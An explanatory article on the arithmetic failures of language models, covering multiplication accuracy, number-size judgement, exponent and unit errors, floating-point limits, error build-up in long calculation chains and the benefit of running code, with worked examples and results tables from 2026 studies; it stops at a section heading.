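Long multiplication consists largely of additions, so Bolton and colleagues tested whether noisy quantisation also explains wrong products. Their 16,991 problems include every multiplication of two numbers with one or two digits each, and random samples of longer multiplications, up to three digits by four digits. The five small models had to answer immediately.

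| Model | Products exactly right | Wrong tens digits with the right parity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

More than half of the problems involve multiplying numbers of at most two digits, which inflates the overall scores. Gemma 4 E2B got 40% of the two-digit by two-digit products right, but only 2.6% of the three-digit by three-digit products and 0.8% of the three-digit by four-digit ones. Qwen3.5-2B did better on the three-digit by three-digit products, getting 26.5% right.

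The bathtub pattern did not appear. For Qwen3.5-2B's two-digit products, the noisy quantisation curve fitted the errors worse than a flat line would (R² of −1.74).

One probable reason is that multiplication can produce much larger carries. When a model adds three numbers, the carry potential always stays below 3. In 99 × 99, the tens column contains 9 × 9 twice, which makes 162, and the carry of 8 from the units column raises it to 170, so the tens column passes on a carry of 17. The other probable reason is that each digit of a product combines several partial products, which have carries of their own. A mistake in any of them can change the final digit by more than one, and the distance to the nearest whole-number boundary no longer predicts much. Carries still make products harder. The models did better on problems without carries, such as 40 × 22, than on problems like 99 × 55, where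 three columns carry.

Qwen3.5-2B's errors had a different pattern. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit usually had the same parity as the right one, meaning both were odd or both were even. For 47 × 36, which is 1,692, the model would be far more likely to answer 1,672 or 1,612 than 1,682. Parity matched in 92.7% of the 3,542 cases where the tens digit was wrong. Random errors would match about 44% of the time, because only four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the right one.

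Periodic waves could explain this, if the fast wave that tracks whether a digit is odd or even remains when the rest of the information about the digit is lost. This explanation would also fit the model's average error of 1.1%, since an error of 2 in the tens digit of 1,692 changes the number by 1.2%. But the researchers looked only at the model's answers, not its internal state, so the explanation is still a guess.

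This explanation is also a guess about one family of models. The pattern was weaker in the other two Qwen models and absent in Gemma and Llama, even when the researchers put spaces between the digits to make Llama read them one at a time. Tracking parity well also doesn't make a model accurate, since the smaller Qwen3.5 model got more products right than the larger one. In the highest columns of Qwen3.5-2B's longest products, the parity pattern disappeared and most errors were off by one, as in addition.

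### Limits without written steps

Frontier models can multiply longer numbers without writing out steps than these small ones can. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models with reasoning switched off, giving each ten solved examples and asking for only the answer. Most models got over 90% of three-digit multiplications right, but frontier models could not do five-digit ones. On 1,000 four-digit problems, the models' accuracy ranged over most of the scale from 0 to 100%.

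| Model | Four-digit products exactly right |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% |
| GLM-5 | 42.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31.5% |

Baherwani and colleagues warn against reading this table as a ranking. Some models wrote out steps despite the instructions, and the researchers discarded those answers. If a model does this mainly on hard problems, the remaining problems are easier and its score is too high. The researchers could stop most models from writing out steps, but not Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5. Scores also depended on the set-up. Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3% through an online service and 90.6% on the researchers' own machines, where its score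 fell to zero when they left out the solved examples.

Other results suggest that accuracy can fall this fast, from almost no mistakes on four-digit products to failure on five-digit ones. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* measures the difficulty of a product by its arithmetic load, C, which is the total number of digits in the two numbers times the number of nonzero digits. For 4,738 × 62, the load is 6 × 6 = 36. For 4,000 × 60, which takes less work because of the zeros, it is only 6 × 2 = 12. Two n-digit numbers without zeros have a load of 4n², which is 36 for three digits, 64 for four and 100 for five.

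For each model, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts accuracy from the load. GPT-5.4's chance of a right answer falls to 50% at a load of 68.6, just above the load for two four-digit numbers. The curves imply the following accuracies for numbers without zeros.

| Model | Load at which accuracy is 50% | 3 × 3 digits | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.0 | 91% | 18% | 0.1% |
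| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.4 | 90% | 21% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.6 | 99% | 68% | 0.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.9 | 98% | 67% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.2 | 97% | 72% | 8% |

This fall is too steep to come from independent errors adding up. Long multiplication takes 16 single-digit products for two four-digit numbers and 25 for two five-digit numbers. If GPT-5.4 had the same chance of error at each of these steps, its 68% accuracy at four digits would imply about 55% at five, but the curve gives less than 1%. The exact percentages depend on the type of curve, and the curves leave much of the variation unexplained, but the researchers also found that accuracy was often close to zero at loads above 100. Close carries gradually reduce accuracy in addition, while long multiplication seems to need more computation than the model can do in the steps available to it.

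The load predicts accuracy about as well when the numbers are given as pictures or speech. In separate checks, the models recognized these numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, so most of their errors were calculation errors. The load measure applies only to single multiplications. A test called GSM-AB varies the number of digits and the number of operations together.

### Limits with written steps

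Writing out the steps should raise the limit, but it is hard to say how much an ordinary chain of thought raises it. Patil and colleagues asked seven models to multiply numbers of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 15 digits step by step. The models, all old by the standards of late 2026, were Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Gemma 3 12B, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3 8B, Ministral 8B and Qwen3 235B. GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 100% up to eight digits. Weaker models broke down at four or six digits, and all seven scored zero at fifteen.

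GPT-4o Mini could have scored 100% without getting a single product of two eight-digit numbers exactly right, because the researchers accepted any answer within 0.5% of the correct one. Such a product has 15 or 16 digits, and an answer could pass with only the first two or three correct.

One of the fifteen-digit problems was 492,950,566,229,566 × 177,454,928,531,585. Rounding the numbers to 4.93 × 10^14 and 1.77 × 10^14 and multiplying them gives a result within 0.25% of the answer, which is close enough to pass. The models did worse at fifteen digits than this shortcut would, so they must have gotten the leading digits or the number of digits wrong, or given no usable answer.

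It is also unclear how many problems these scores are based on. The study describes 50 problems at each level of difficulty, yet some of its other tests have scores of 17% and 67%, which 50 problems can't produce. The study supports little more than a rough conclusion that models of this generation could give approximately correct products up to a limit somewhere between four and eight digits.

### Limits with long reasoning

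Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens on a single multiplication, checking and redoing their work. Kreitner and colleagues compared models at their lowest and highest reasoning settings on 500 multiplications. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits, and many were decimals. An answer counted only if it was right to 15 significant digits.

| Model | Little or no reasoning | Maximum reasoning | Tokens per product at maximum |
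|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| GPT OSS 120B | – | 87.2% | 1,820 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% | 64.2% | 5,789 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% | 6,921 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 42.2% | 11,901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6% | 27.8% | 13,698 |

The researchers say a single calculation takes 5,000 to 30,000 tokens. That is about right for many of the harder tasks, but GPT OSS 120B used far fewer on multiplication and came second. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the most tokens and had the lowest accuracy. Extra reasoning helped every model they tested at both settings, but a model also has to use the extra tokens well, and the length of its output is a poor guide to whether its answer is right.

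These scores mix easy and hard problems, so they don't show at how many digits each model starts to fail. Some other operations are much more demanding. At maximum reasoning, GPT-5 got 98.4% of additions and 91.4% of divisions exactly right, but only 46.8% of powers and roots, using an average of 28,086 tokens on each power or root. For the standard deviation of two to five numbers, it was right 34.4% of the time. Many of these wrong answers would be accurate enough for practical purposes. On average, GPT-5's powers and roots were correct to about 12 of the 15 significant digits. At its lowest reasoning setting, its products were correct to between four and five significant digits.

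The best evidence on how many digits a model can multiply with long reasoning comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro. It made no mistakes in the original tests of *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, which went up to five digits by five, a load of 100 on the paper's measure of difficulty. When the researchers gave it longer numbers, it began to make mistakes at a load of around 360, about the difficulty of multiplying two ten-digit numbers such as 1,632,178,320 and 5,683,473,970. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed more than an hour for each set of problems that the other models finished in minutes, and it wrote at least ten times as much text.

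The flagship models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, are newer than GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and can probably handle longer numbers. How much longer is hard to infer from the earlier models, because progress has been uneven. Accuracy on four-digit products without written steps rose from 33.2% with GPT-5.2 to 98.5% with GPT-5.5, while Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.5.

Multiplying through long reasoning takes far more tokens than calling a calculator, which takes a few dozen. The calculator's accuracy also doesn't depend on how many carries the numbers produce. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it was the only system in their test whose accuracy stayed close to 100% as the numbers grew to 100 digits. It still made some errors, either because it didn't use the code or because it copied the result incorrectly.

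## Why do very large and very small quantities go wrong, even with a calculator?

A calculator does the digit-by-digit arithmetic that models do badly, but the model still has to enter the right quantities and choose a method that suits the tool. Both are harder when the numbers are extreme. The model may misjudge how large a number is, or lose an exponent or a unit between steps. The tool can also give a wrong answer to correct input, because ordinary software keeps only about 16 significant digits. Each fault needs a different remedy, and a wrong answer such as zero or 10^30 doesn't show which fault caused it.

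### Judging the size of a number

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) tested seven open models with seven or eight billion parameters on 1,600 questions like "Which is larger, 580 or 5.7 × 10^2?" Each question paired a number in ordinary notation with one in scientific notation (here, 5.7 × 10^2 is 570). The models saw one solved example and had to answer directly. They were right 50% to 70% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. They made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation.

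The models' internal states contained information that their answers lacked. For each model, the researchers trained a probe to identify the larger number from the model's state at the end of the question, and the probes were right more than 93% of the time. Other probes estimated the size of a single number. For Mistral-7B, the median error of these estimates was 2.3% on the test questions and 19% on numbers in scientific papers, which is usually close enough to get the order of magnitude right.

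| Model | Stated answer right | Probe right | Stated answer right after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% |

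The comparison between probes and stated answers is a little unfair to the models, because the probes learned from 8,000 questions and the models saw only one solved example. After training on the same questions, the models stated the right answer 91.6% of the time on average. At least one of the low scores also had little to do with the size of the numbers, because Llama 2 always chose the number in the same position as the right answer in the solved example, even after the researchers swapped the positions.

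When the researchers rewarded the models during training for a clearer internal comparison as well as for right answers, the average rose further, to 94.8%. This suggests that the internal information affects a model's answers, although one of the seven models got slightly worse.

Larger models have less of this trouble. GPT-4.1 got 94.2% right when given one example. But when the two numbers were within about 7% of each other, GPT-4.1 and its smaller version were right only 75% to 85% of the time, even with more examples.

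The numbers in this test had two to nine digits, and all the exponents were positive, so the results don't show how well a model judges 10^-21. The models also couldn't write out steps. If they had been able to take the single step of converting 5.7 × 10^2 to 570, each question would have become one that they always got right. The weakness is therefore most likely to matter when a model reads a tool's result and comments on it immediately, such as when it says whether 8.4 × 10^-3 is above a safety limit of 0.01.

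### Losing an exponent or a unit

The Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates an object's temperature to the heat it radiates, is about 5.670374 × 10^-8 in standard units. Getting the last digit of 5.670374 wrong changes the constant by less than one part in a million, but getting the exponent wrong changes it by a factor of ten or more. Unit mistakes carry the same risk, since treating cubic centimetres as cubic metres makes a volume a million times too large.

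Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions*, looked for such errors in GPT-5.2's answers to 580 textbook problems from SciBench. Without tools, GPT-5.2 got 437 right (75.3%). Graduate students in physics and applied mathematics then sorted its wrong answers by cause.

| Cause of the error | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong reasoning, formula or final quantity | 52.9% |
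| Off by more than a factor of 100 | 35.7% |
| Off by 5% to 20% | 10.0% |
| Wrong sign | 1.4% |

The researchers think the answers that were off by more than a factor of 100 came from mishandled units or exponents in otherwise sensible solutions. If so, these mistakes were the second most common reason a strong model from late 2025 failed.

This figure is uncertain because GPT-5.2 got 143 problems wrong, but the four percentages correspond exactly to 37, 25, 7 and 1 cases out of 70. Errors of scale affected about 4% of the 580 problems if there were only 25 of them, or about 9% if they made up the same share of all 143 wrong answers.

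The size of an error also doesn't show what caused it. Zhang and colleagues give 2.6 × 10^-10 versus 2.6 as an example of a scale error. But 2.6 × 10^-10 metres is 2.6 ångströms, so a mismatch like this could also occur because the answer key uses a different unit. They acknowledge that some SciBench problems don't state their units clearly. The answer to one of these is 27 or 113 kilojoules per mole, depending on the unit of a force constant.

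Their worked example of a scale error doesn't fit the category. It asks when a ball thrown upward at 20 metres per second returns to the ground. GPT-5.2 answered 4.04 seconds, about six times the answer key's 0.68, and the researchers conclude that the model used the Moon's gravity. But the time is twice the speed divided by the acceleration of gravity, which is 4.08 seconds on Earth and 24.5 seconds on the Moon. The answer key is therefore wrong for the question as printed, and the model was nearly right.

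Grading software can create scale errors too. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that checks models' claims against databases. The researchers asked four models for 35 physical constants. At first, the models seemed to get 84% right without the system and 99% with it. The researchers then reviewed every apparent error line by line.

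About 23 of the roughly 29 errors came from the parser, the program that extracts the number from the model's text. The model had written the correct value, such as 1.602176634 × 10^-19 for the charge of an electron, but the parser dropped the exponent and recorded 1.602176634. The checking system appeared to fix these errors because it asked the model again, and the model repeated the same value in a format that the parser could read. With a better parser, accuracy was 95.0% without the checking system and 95.7% with it.

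The researchers found a similar fault when they asked the models for the half-lives of 63 isotopes, which range from tiny fractions of a second to billions of years. Using a parser that misread numbers with commas and powers of ten, they first measured the models' error rate at 40%. After they repaired the parser, the models scored 81%.

A few of the errors were real. Qwen3-235B left the factor of 10^-8 off the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. With that value, the calculated radiation from a square metre of the Sun's surface would be 6.3 × 10^15 watts instead of 6.3 × 10^7. Another answer gave a value for the Josephson constant, which links voltage to frequency, that was off by a factor of a thousand. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 got all 35 constants right.

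The audit gives a reason to distrust any count of scale errors when nobody has compared the model's original text with the number the software graded. It doesn't refute the SciBench analysis, because recalling a constant is much easier than carrying it through a long solution, and because people reviewed GPT-5.2's wrong answers and so had a chance to notice misread exponents.

Running code gives a model fewer chances to lose an exponent. Once a program has stored 5.670374e-8 under a name, every later line that uses the name gets the whole value. The model can still type the constant wrongly, and ordinary numbers in Python have no units, so Python will add metres to kilometres without raising an error. On 107 SciBench problems that Zhang and colleagues selected partly for their difficulty, GPT-5.2 scored 44.9% without tools and 49.5% when it could write and run code. They don't report how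 many of the remaining errors were errors of scale.

### How the tool runs out of precision

Most software stores non-whole numbers in double precision, a 64-bit floating-point format that keeps about 16 significant digits and a separate exponent. The largest number it can hold is about 1.8 × 10^308, and the smallest above zero is about 5 × 10^-324. The gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. It is about 1.1 × 10^-16 just below 1 and about 1.5 × 10^-8 near 100 million.

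Overflow occurs when a result is too large for the number format, and underflow when it is too close to zero. Cancellation occurs when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers. The leading digits cancel out, leaving mostly rounding errors from earlier steps.

| Calculation | Correct result | Double precision | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^200 × 10^200 | 10^400 | infinity | overflow |
| 0.4^1000 | 1.15 × 10^-398 | 0 | underflow |
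| Smaller root of x² + 10^8·x + 1 = 0, from the usual formula | −1.00 × 10^-8 | −0.745 × 10^-8 | cancellation |

Python performs all three calculations without an error message. An answer of infinity looks suspicious, but the zero might be mistaken for a rounded result, and the root looks like any other number although it is 25% off. The last two are silent tool errors, even though the software worked as designed.

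Logarithms solve the first two problems because they turn multiplication into addition. If a thousand independent events each have a probability of 0.4, the chance that they all happen is 0.4^1000. Its base-10 logarithm is 1,000 × log(0.4), or −397.94, which any calculator can handle, so the program never has to store the tiny number itself. To turn this back into an ordinary number, write −397.94 as −398 + 0.06. Since 10^0.06 is about 1.15, the probability is about 1.15 × 10^-398.

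Cancellation usually calls for a different formula. The usual one for the smaller root is

x = (−b + √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a

With b = 10^8 and a = c = 1, the square root is about 99,999,999.99999998, so the top line subtracts two numbers that agree in their first 15 digits or so. Multiplying the top and bottom by (−b − √(b² − 4ac)) gives a formula with the same value:

x = 2c / (−b − √(b² − 4ac))

Here the two large numbers have the same sign, nothing cancels, and the result is −1.00 × 10^-8.

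A model can also avoid double precision. Python stores whole numbers exactly at any length, so it can calculate 10**400 even though 10.0**400 fails. Libraries such as mpmath let the user choose the number of digits, and Wolfram Alpha can work with exact fractions. But the model has to recognise that the calculation needs one of these before it writes the request.

### A molecule near the speed of light

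Two of Davis and Aaronson's problems from 2023 show how much the choice of method matters. In one, a single molecule of sodium chloride has the same kinetic energy as a solid zinc tetrahedron moving at 100 metres per second. The task is to find 1 − v/c, where v is the molecule's speed and c is the speed of light.

With edges of 2 centimetres, the tetrahedron has a mass of 6.73 grams and a kinetic energy of 33.7 joules. For a molecule with the same energy and a mass of 9.7 × 10^-26 kilograms, the school formula ½mv² would give a speed about 88,000 times that of light, so the problem requires special relativity.

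In relativity, the kinetic energy is (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). The molecule's mc² is 8.73 × 10^-9 joules. Dividing 33.7 joules by this gives a γ of about 3.86 × 10^9.

The obvious next step is to solve for v/c and subtract it from 1:

1 − v/c = 1 − √(1 − 1/γ²)

In double precision, this calculation returns zero. The term 1/γ² is about 6.7 × 10^-20, and the largest number below 1 that the format can hold is 1 − 1.1 × 10^-16. The computer therefore rounds 1 − 1/γ² to exactly 1, takes the square root, and subtracts 1 from 1. A zero would mean that the molecule moves at the speed of light, which nothing with mass can do.

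A little algebra avoids the subtraction. The definition of γ can be rearranged as

(1 − v/c)(1 + v/c) = 1/γ²

Since v is almost equal to c, the second bracket is almost exactly 2. Dividing by it gives

1 − v/c ≈ 1/(2γ²) ≈ 3.36 × 10^-20

The approximation is far more accurate than the data, and a pocket calculator can evaluate it. The original formula also works if the program carries 50 digits, because about 30 of them are still accurate after the subtraction. Davis and Aaronson's published answer was off by a factor of four because their code left out the ½ in the tetrahedron's kinetic energy. That doubled γ, which the formula squares.

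This is one of GPT-4's failures with extreme numbers, but the mistake was in the physics. With both plug-ins, GPT-4 used the non-relativistic formula, so it never reached the point where rounding mattered, and more digits would not have helped.

### Two points in a huge sphere

The other problem is to find, to within 1%, the probability that two points placed at random in a sphere of radius 10^7 are less than 1 apart.

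Wherever the first point lies, the second has to fall inside a small sphere of radius 1 around it. The probability is the volume of the small sphere divided by the volume of the large one. The factor of 4π/3 appears in both volumes and cancels, which leaves

(1 / 10^7)³ = 10^-21

This is too high by less than one part in a million, because part of the small sphere sticks out of the large one when the first point is very close to the surface.

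Double precision has no difficulty with 10^-21, which is far above its lower limit. With Code Interpreter, GPT-4 failed because it tried to find the probability by simulation: it had the computer draw random pairs of points and count how many were close together. This is a sensible way to estimate a probability of 10% or even 0.1%. For an event with probability p, the typical relative error after N draws is about

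1/√(pN)

To bring this down to 1%, the simulation has to find about 10,000 close pairs, so it needs 10^25 draws (10,000 / 10^-21). A computer that tested a billion pairs per second would take more than 300 million years. Any simulation of practical length will almost certainly find no close pairs and estimate the probability as zero.

With Wolfram Alpha, GPT-4 reached the right answer, but the software didn't simplify it, and the testers gave it three quarters of a point. Even if the code for the simulation had been flawless, the result would have been useless, because zero hits in a million draws shows only that the probability is probably below a few in a million.

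### Can models choose a safer formula?

The algebra in the zinc problem is an example of stabilising an expression, which means replacing it with a mathematically equal one that loses fewer digits on a computer. Nguyen, Sundararajah and Gulzar (2026), in *Assessing Large Language Models for Stabilizing Numerical Expressions in Scientific Software*, asked four models to do this for 2,037 expressions. They built new expressions by inserting formulas from an existing collection into one another, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

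They compared the models with Herbie, a conventional program that searches for more accurate versions of a formula by applying algebraic rules. They calculated each version at hundreds of inputs or more, in double precision and with 256 bits, and counted how many bits of the double-precision result were wrong. They accepted a rewrite only if it also passed tests of mathematical equivalence to the original.

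Herbie improved 93.7% of the expressions. The study gives 67.2% for the four language models, but that figure seems to count every expression that at least one of them improved. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.8, improved 45.5%, and GPT-OSS 120B improved 42.5%. Phi4, which has 14 billion parameters, improved about 15%.

The models did well when one familiar identity removed the problem. One expression contained 1 − cos u, which loses accuracy to cancellation when u is small because cos u is then almost 1. Claude Opus 4.8 replaced it with 2 sin²(u/2), which is equal but has no subtraction. The average error fell from 4.5 bits to 2.6. Herbie kept the subtraction and approximated other parts of the expression, which raised the error to 15.3 bits. Of the 129 expressions that Herbie couldn't improve, at least one model improved 79.

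The models often changed the value of an expression while trying to preserve it. Claude Opus 4.8 removed all the conditions from about 15% of the expressions it rewrote, leaving a single rule where a formula had separate rules for large and small inputs. Of its rewrites that kept the basic structure, about 35% still failed the test for equal value, compared with about 57% for Phi4. Some of the rewrites that failed may have been good. As Nguyen and colleagues describe the test, it rechecks only small differences at high precision, so it could reject a good rewrite because the original was badly inaccurate.

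Long constants caused the most trouble. The models improved 8% to 22% of the 277 expressions that contained them, while Herbie, which copies constants exactly, improved 88.1%. GPT-OSS splits −5.99633501014107895267e1 (the e1 means "times ten") into twelve tokens and has to reproduce every one. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low scores to this splitting, though they didn't test the explanation separately. In one of their examples, Phi4 kept nearly all the digits of two constants but changed their exponents from 29 to 80 and 79.

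In one version of the test, the models made up to five attempts and saw the measured error of each earlier attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 improved 44.6% of the expressions this way, slightly fewer than with five separate attempts and no feedback.

These expressions are much harder than most formulas people need, with 76 operations on average and 2,474 in the longest. A model that fails on them may still give the standard textbook result that 1 − v/c is close to 1/(2γ²) for a very fast particle. For long scientific code, Nguyen and colleagues suggest using a model to generate rewrites and Herbie to check and refine them. Choosing the best result from Herbie and the four models would have improved about 97.5% of the expressions in their test.

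## Why do chains of easy steps fail, and how much does running code help?

If a model gets each step of a calculation right 99% of the time, it will finish a 50-step calculation without a mistake only about 61% of the time. The simplest account of such failures assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability p, that the steps are independent, and that nothing corrects a mistake. The chance of getting all n steps right is then

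p^n

and 0.99^50 is about 0.61. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how many steps a model can take before its success rate drops to a chosen level s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. A model that is right 99.9% of the time has the same chance of completing about 693. A test of single steps would hardly distinguish the two models, but the second can handle calculations ten times as long.

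Real calculations fit the formula only loosely, because some steps are much harder than others and models catch some of their own mistakes. The formula also leaves out mistakes in working out which steps are needed, which are often why a calculation goes wrong.

The difference appears after only two or three steps. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) reports how 14 models did on medical arithmetic that takes one, two or three operations. The figures in brackets are what the formula predicts from each model's one-step score.

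| Model | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.5% | 92.5% (93.1%) | 88.5% (89.9%) |
| Qwen3 | 95.5% | 84.5% (91.2%) | 68.0% (87.1%) |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 96.0% | 94.0% (92.2%) | 93.0% (88.5%) |

GPT-4.1-mini follows the formula closely. The ordinary Qwen3 does much worse than predicted, and the reasoning version does better. The questions also differ in ways other than the number of steps, since one medical model, Huatuo-o1, scored slightly higher on three-step questions (54%) than on one-step questions (51%).

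### How errors build up in long chains

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires almost no planning or knowledge. The model receives a list that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. When they answered without written steps, all but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

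The models also became less accurate as a run went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. They counted a new answer as correct if the model added the next number correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more often the model got turn 100 wrong. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, in which models learn to continue a text in a likely way, since another error is a likely continuation of a text full of errors.

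Larger models were just as prone to this, but reasoning removed the effect. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were correct.

Reasoning also allows much longer chains within a single answer. The researchers gave models many words at once and found the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written steps, even very large models such as DeepSeek V3 could not get past six. By the compounding formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to one error in about 9,750 additions. But a model can add the numbers of a long sum in any order and recheck part of it, so this is easier than a chain in which each step needs the result of the last.

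Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, tested chains of that harder kind. They gave 15 open models two starting numbers and a list of instructions that each used earlier results, such as "S5 = S4 / S2". The average score fell from 63% for 5 steps to 20% for 95 steps.

Here the formula's prediction is far too low. A score of 63% on five steps implies about 91% accuracy per step, which would put the score at 95 steps close to zero (0.91^95). Averaging across models and operations probably explains much of the gap. The models ranged from 1.5 billion parameters to over a trillion, and scores were about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Most of the right answers at 95 steps presumably came from strong models on easy lists.

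Seven of the models reached the right final answer on 12% to 20% of the problems despite getting an intermediate step wrong, which can happen when no later step uses the wrong value.

Panda and colleagues also looked at the first error in each written solution. Arithmetic slips were the most common. But the share of first errors where the model lost its place, such as by skipping a step or using the wrong earlier result, rose from 22.5% with 5-step lists to 36.3% with 95-step lists. At 95 steps, 43% of the responses marked wrong contained no answer that the grading software could read, which means that many failures were not calculation errors.

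### Why repeating a step may not help

Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that having a model do each step several times and taking the majority answer often fails, because errors cluster on a few steps instead of being scattered at random. They used a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places by slides and jumps. With 13 pieces on each side, the puzzle takes 195 moves, and the prompt explained the best strategy. The models almost never went wrong on most moves, but in the larger puzzles o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time.

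Suppose, as an invented example, that accuracy averages 99.6% over 195 steps, and that all wrong attempts at any given step produce the same wrong answer.

| Accuracy of the steps | Whole chain right, one attempt per step | Whole chain right, majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 99.6% on every step | 46% | 99% |
| 99.9% on 194 steps, 42% on one | 35% | 38% |

In the second case, the wrong answer usually wins the vote on the hard step, and adding votes would only make that more certain. Pushkin and Abbé had more success when they made the model plan eight moves ahead wherever its attempts disagreed, because a bad move then often led to a visible contradiction. With this method, o4-mini solved puzzles with 13 pieces on each side, whereas it failed beyond 11 when it worked out each move in isolation. Different models also had trouble with mostly different moves, so checking an answer with another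 model may work better than asking the same one again.

### The pendulum problem

In the pendulum problem, the model has to find the steps itself, whereas puzzles and word lists come with their steps laid out. The problem is one of two examples that Davis and Aaronson gave of GPT-4's weakness at combining calculations.

A pendulum hangs on a 2-metre cord from a ceiling 3 metres above the floor. Someone pulls it 25 degrees to one side and lets go. The cord is cut when it is 10 degrees past the vertical on the far side, and the bob, the weight on the end, falls to the floor. How far from the point of release does it land?

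Energy gives the speed at the moment of the cut. The bob is then lower than it was at release by 2 × (cos 10° − cos 25°), or 0.157 metres. With gravity at 9.8 m/s², its speed is

√(2 × 9.8 × 0.157) = 1.754 m/s

At that moment the bob is moving at right angles to the cord, so its path slopes upward at 10 degrees. Its velocity has a forward part of 1.754 × cos 10° = 1.728 m/s and an upward part of 1.754 × sin 10° = 0.305 m/s.

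The bob starts its flight 1.030 metres above the floor. The time until it lands comes from the usual equation for a falling object:

t = (0.305 + √(0.305² + 2 × 9.8 × 1.030)) / 9.8 = 0.491 s

In that time it travels 1.728 × 0.491 = 0.848 metres forward.

The last stage is geometry. The release point was 0.845 metres behind the lowest point of the swing, and the cut came 0.347 metres beyond it. Adding the flight gives a horizontal distance of 2.040 metres. The release point was also 1.187 metres above the floor, so the answer is

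√(2.040² + 1.187²) = 2.36 m

Each stage needs only school physics, but GPT-4 misunderstood the problem whichever of the two plug-ins it used. In 2024, o1-preview did nearly everything right. According to Davis, its one mistake was treating the bob as moving downward when the cord was cut.

Davis doesn't give the model's final number, but we can calculate the effect of the mistake. With −0.305 in place of 0.305 at the start of the formula, the flight lasts 0.429 seconds, the bob travels 0.740 metres, and the answer becomes 2.27 metres. This is 3.9% too small, so it would fail a test with a 1% tolerance but pass one with a 5% tolerance.

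The answer of 2.27 metres looks plausible because it has the right unit and a sensible size. Checking the energy would not expose the mistake, because the bob hits the floor at the same speed whether it starts off upward or downward. A calculator or computer program would have accepted −0.305 as readily as 0.305.

### Writing a program or running it?

When a model writes a program for a computer to run, the model expresses its solution in code instead of words, and the computer does the calculation. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated these two changes by adding a condition in which the model wrote a program and then worked through it in its own text.

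| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Model reasons in words | 17.2% |
| Model writes a program and works through it itself | 17.4% |
| Model writes the same program and Python runs it | 48.8% |

So writing code made no measurable difference, and the whole gain came from running it. In 33% of cases, Python's result was right and the model's own was wrong, while the reverse happened in 1.6%.

The test covered 40 kinds of task, from arithmetic and sorting to hard optimisation problems. It used six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, that were well behind the best of 2026. A stronger model could probably follow its own programs more accurately, which would shrink the gap. The figure of 48.8% also means that running the program failed to produce a right answer about half the time.

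### GSM-AB

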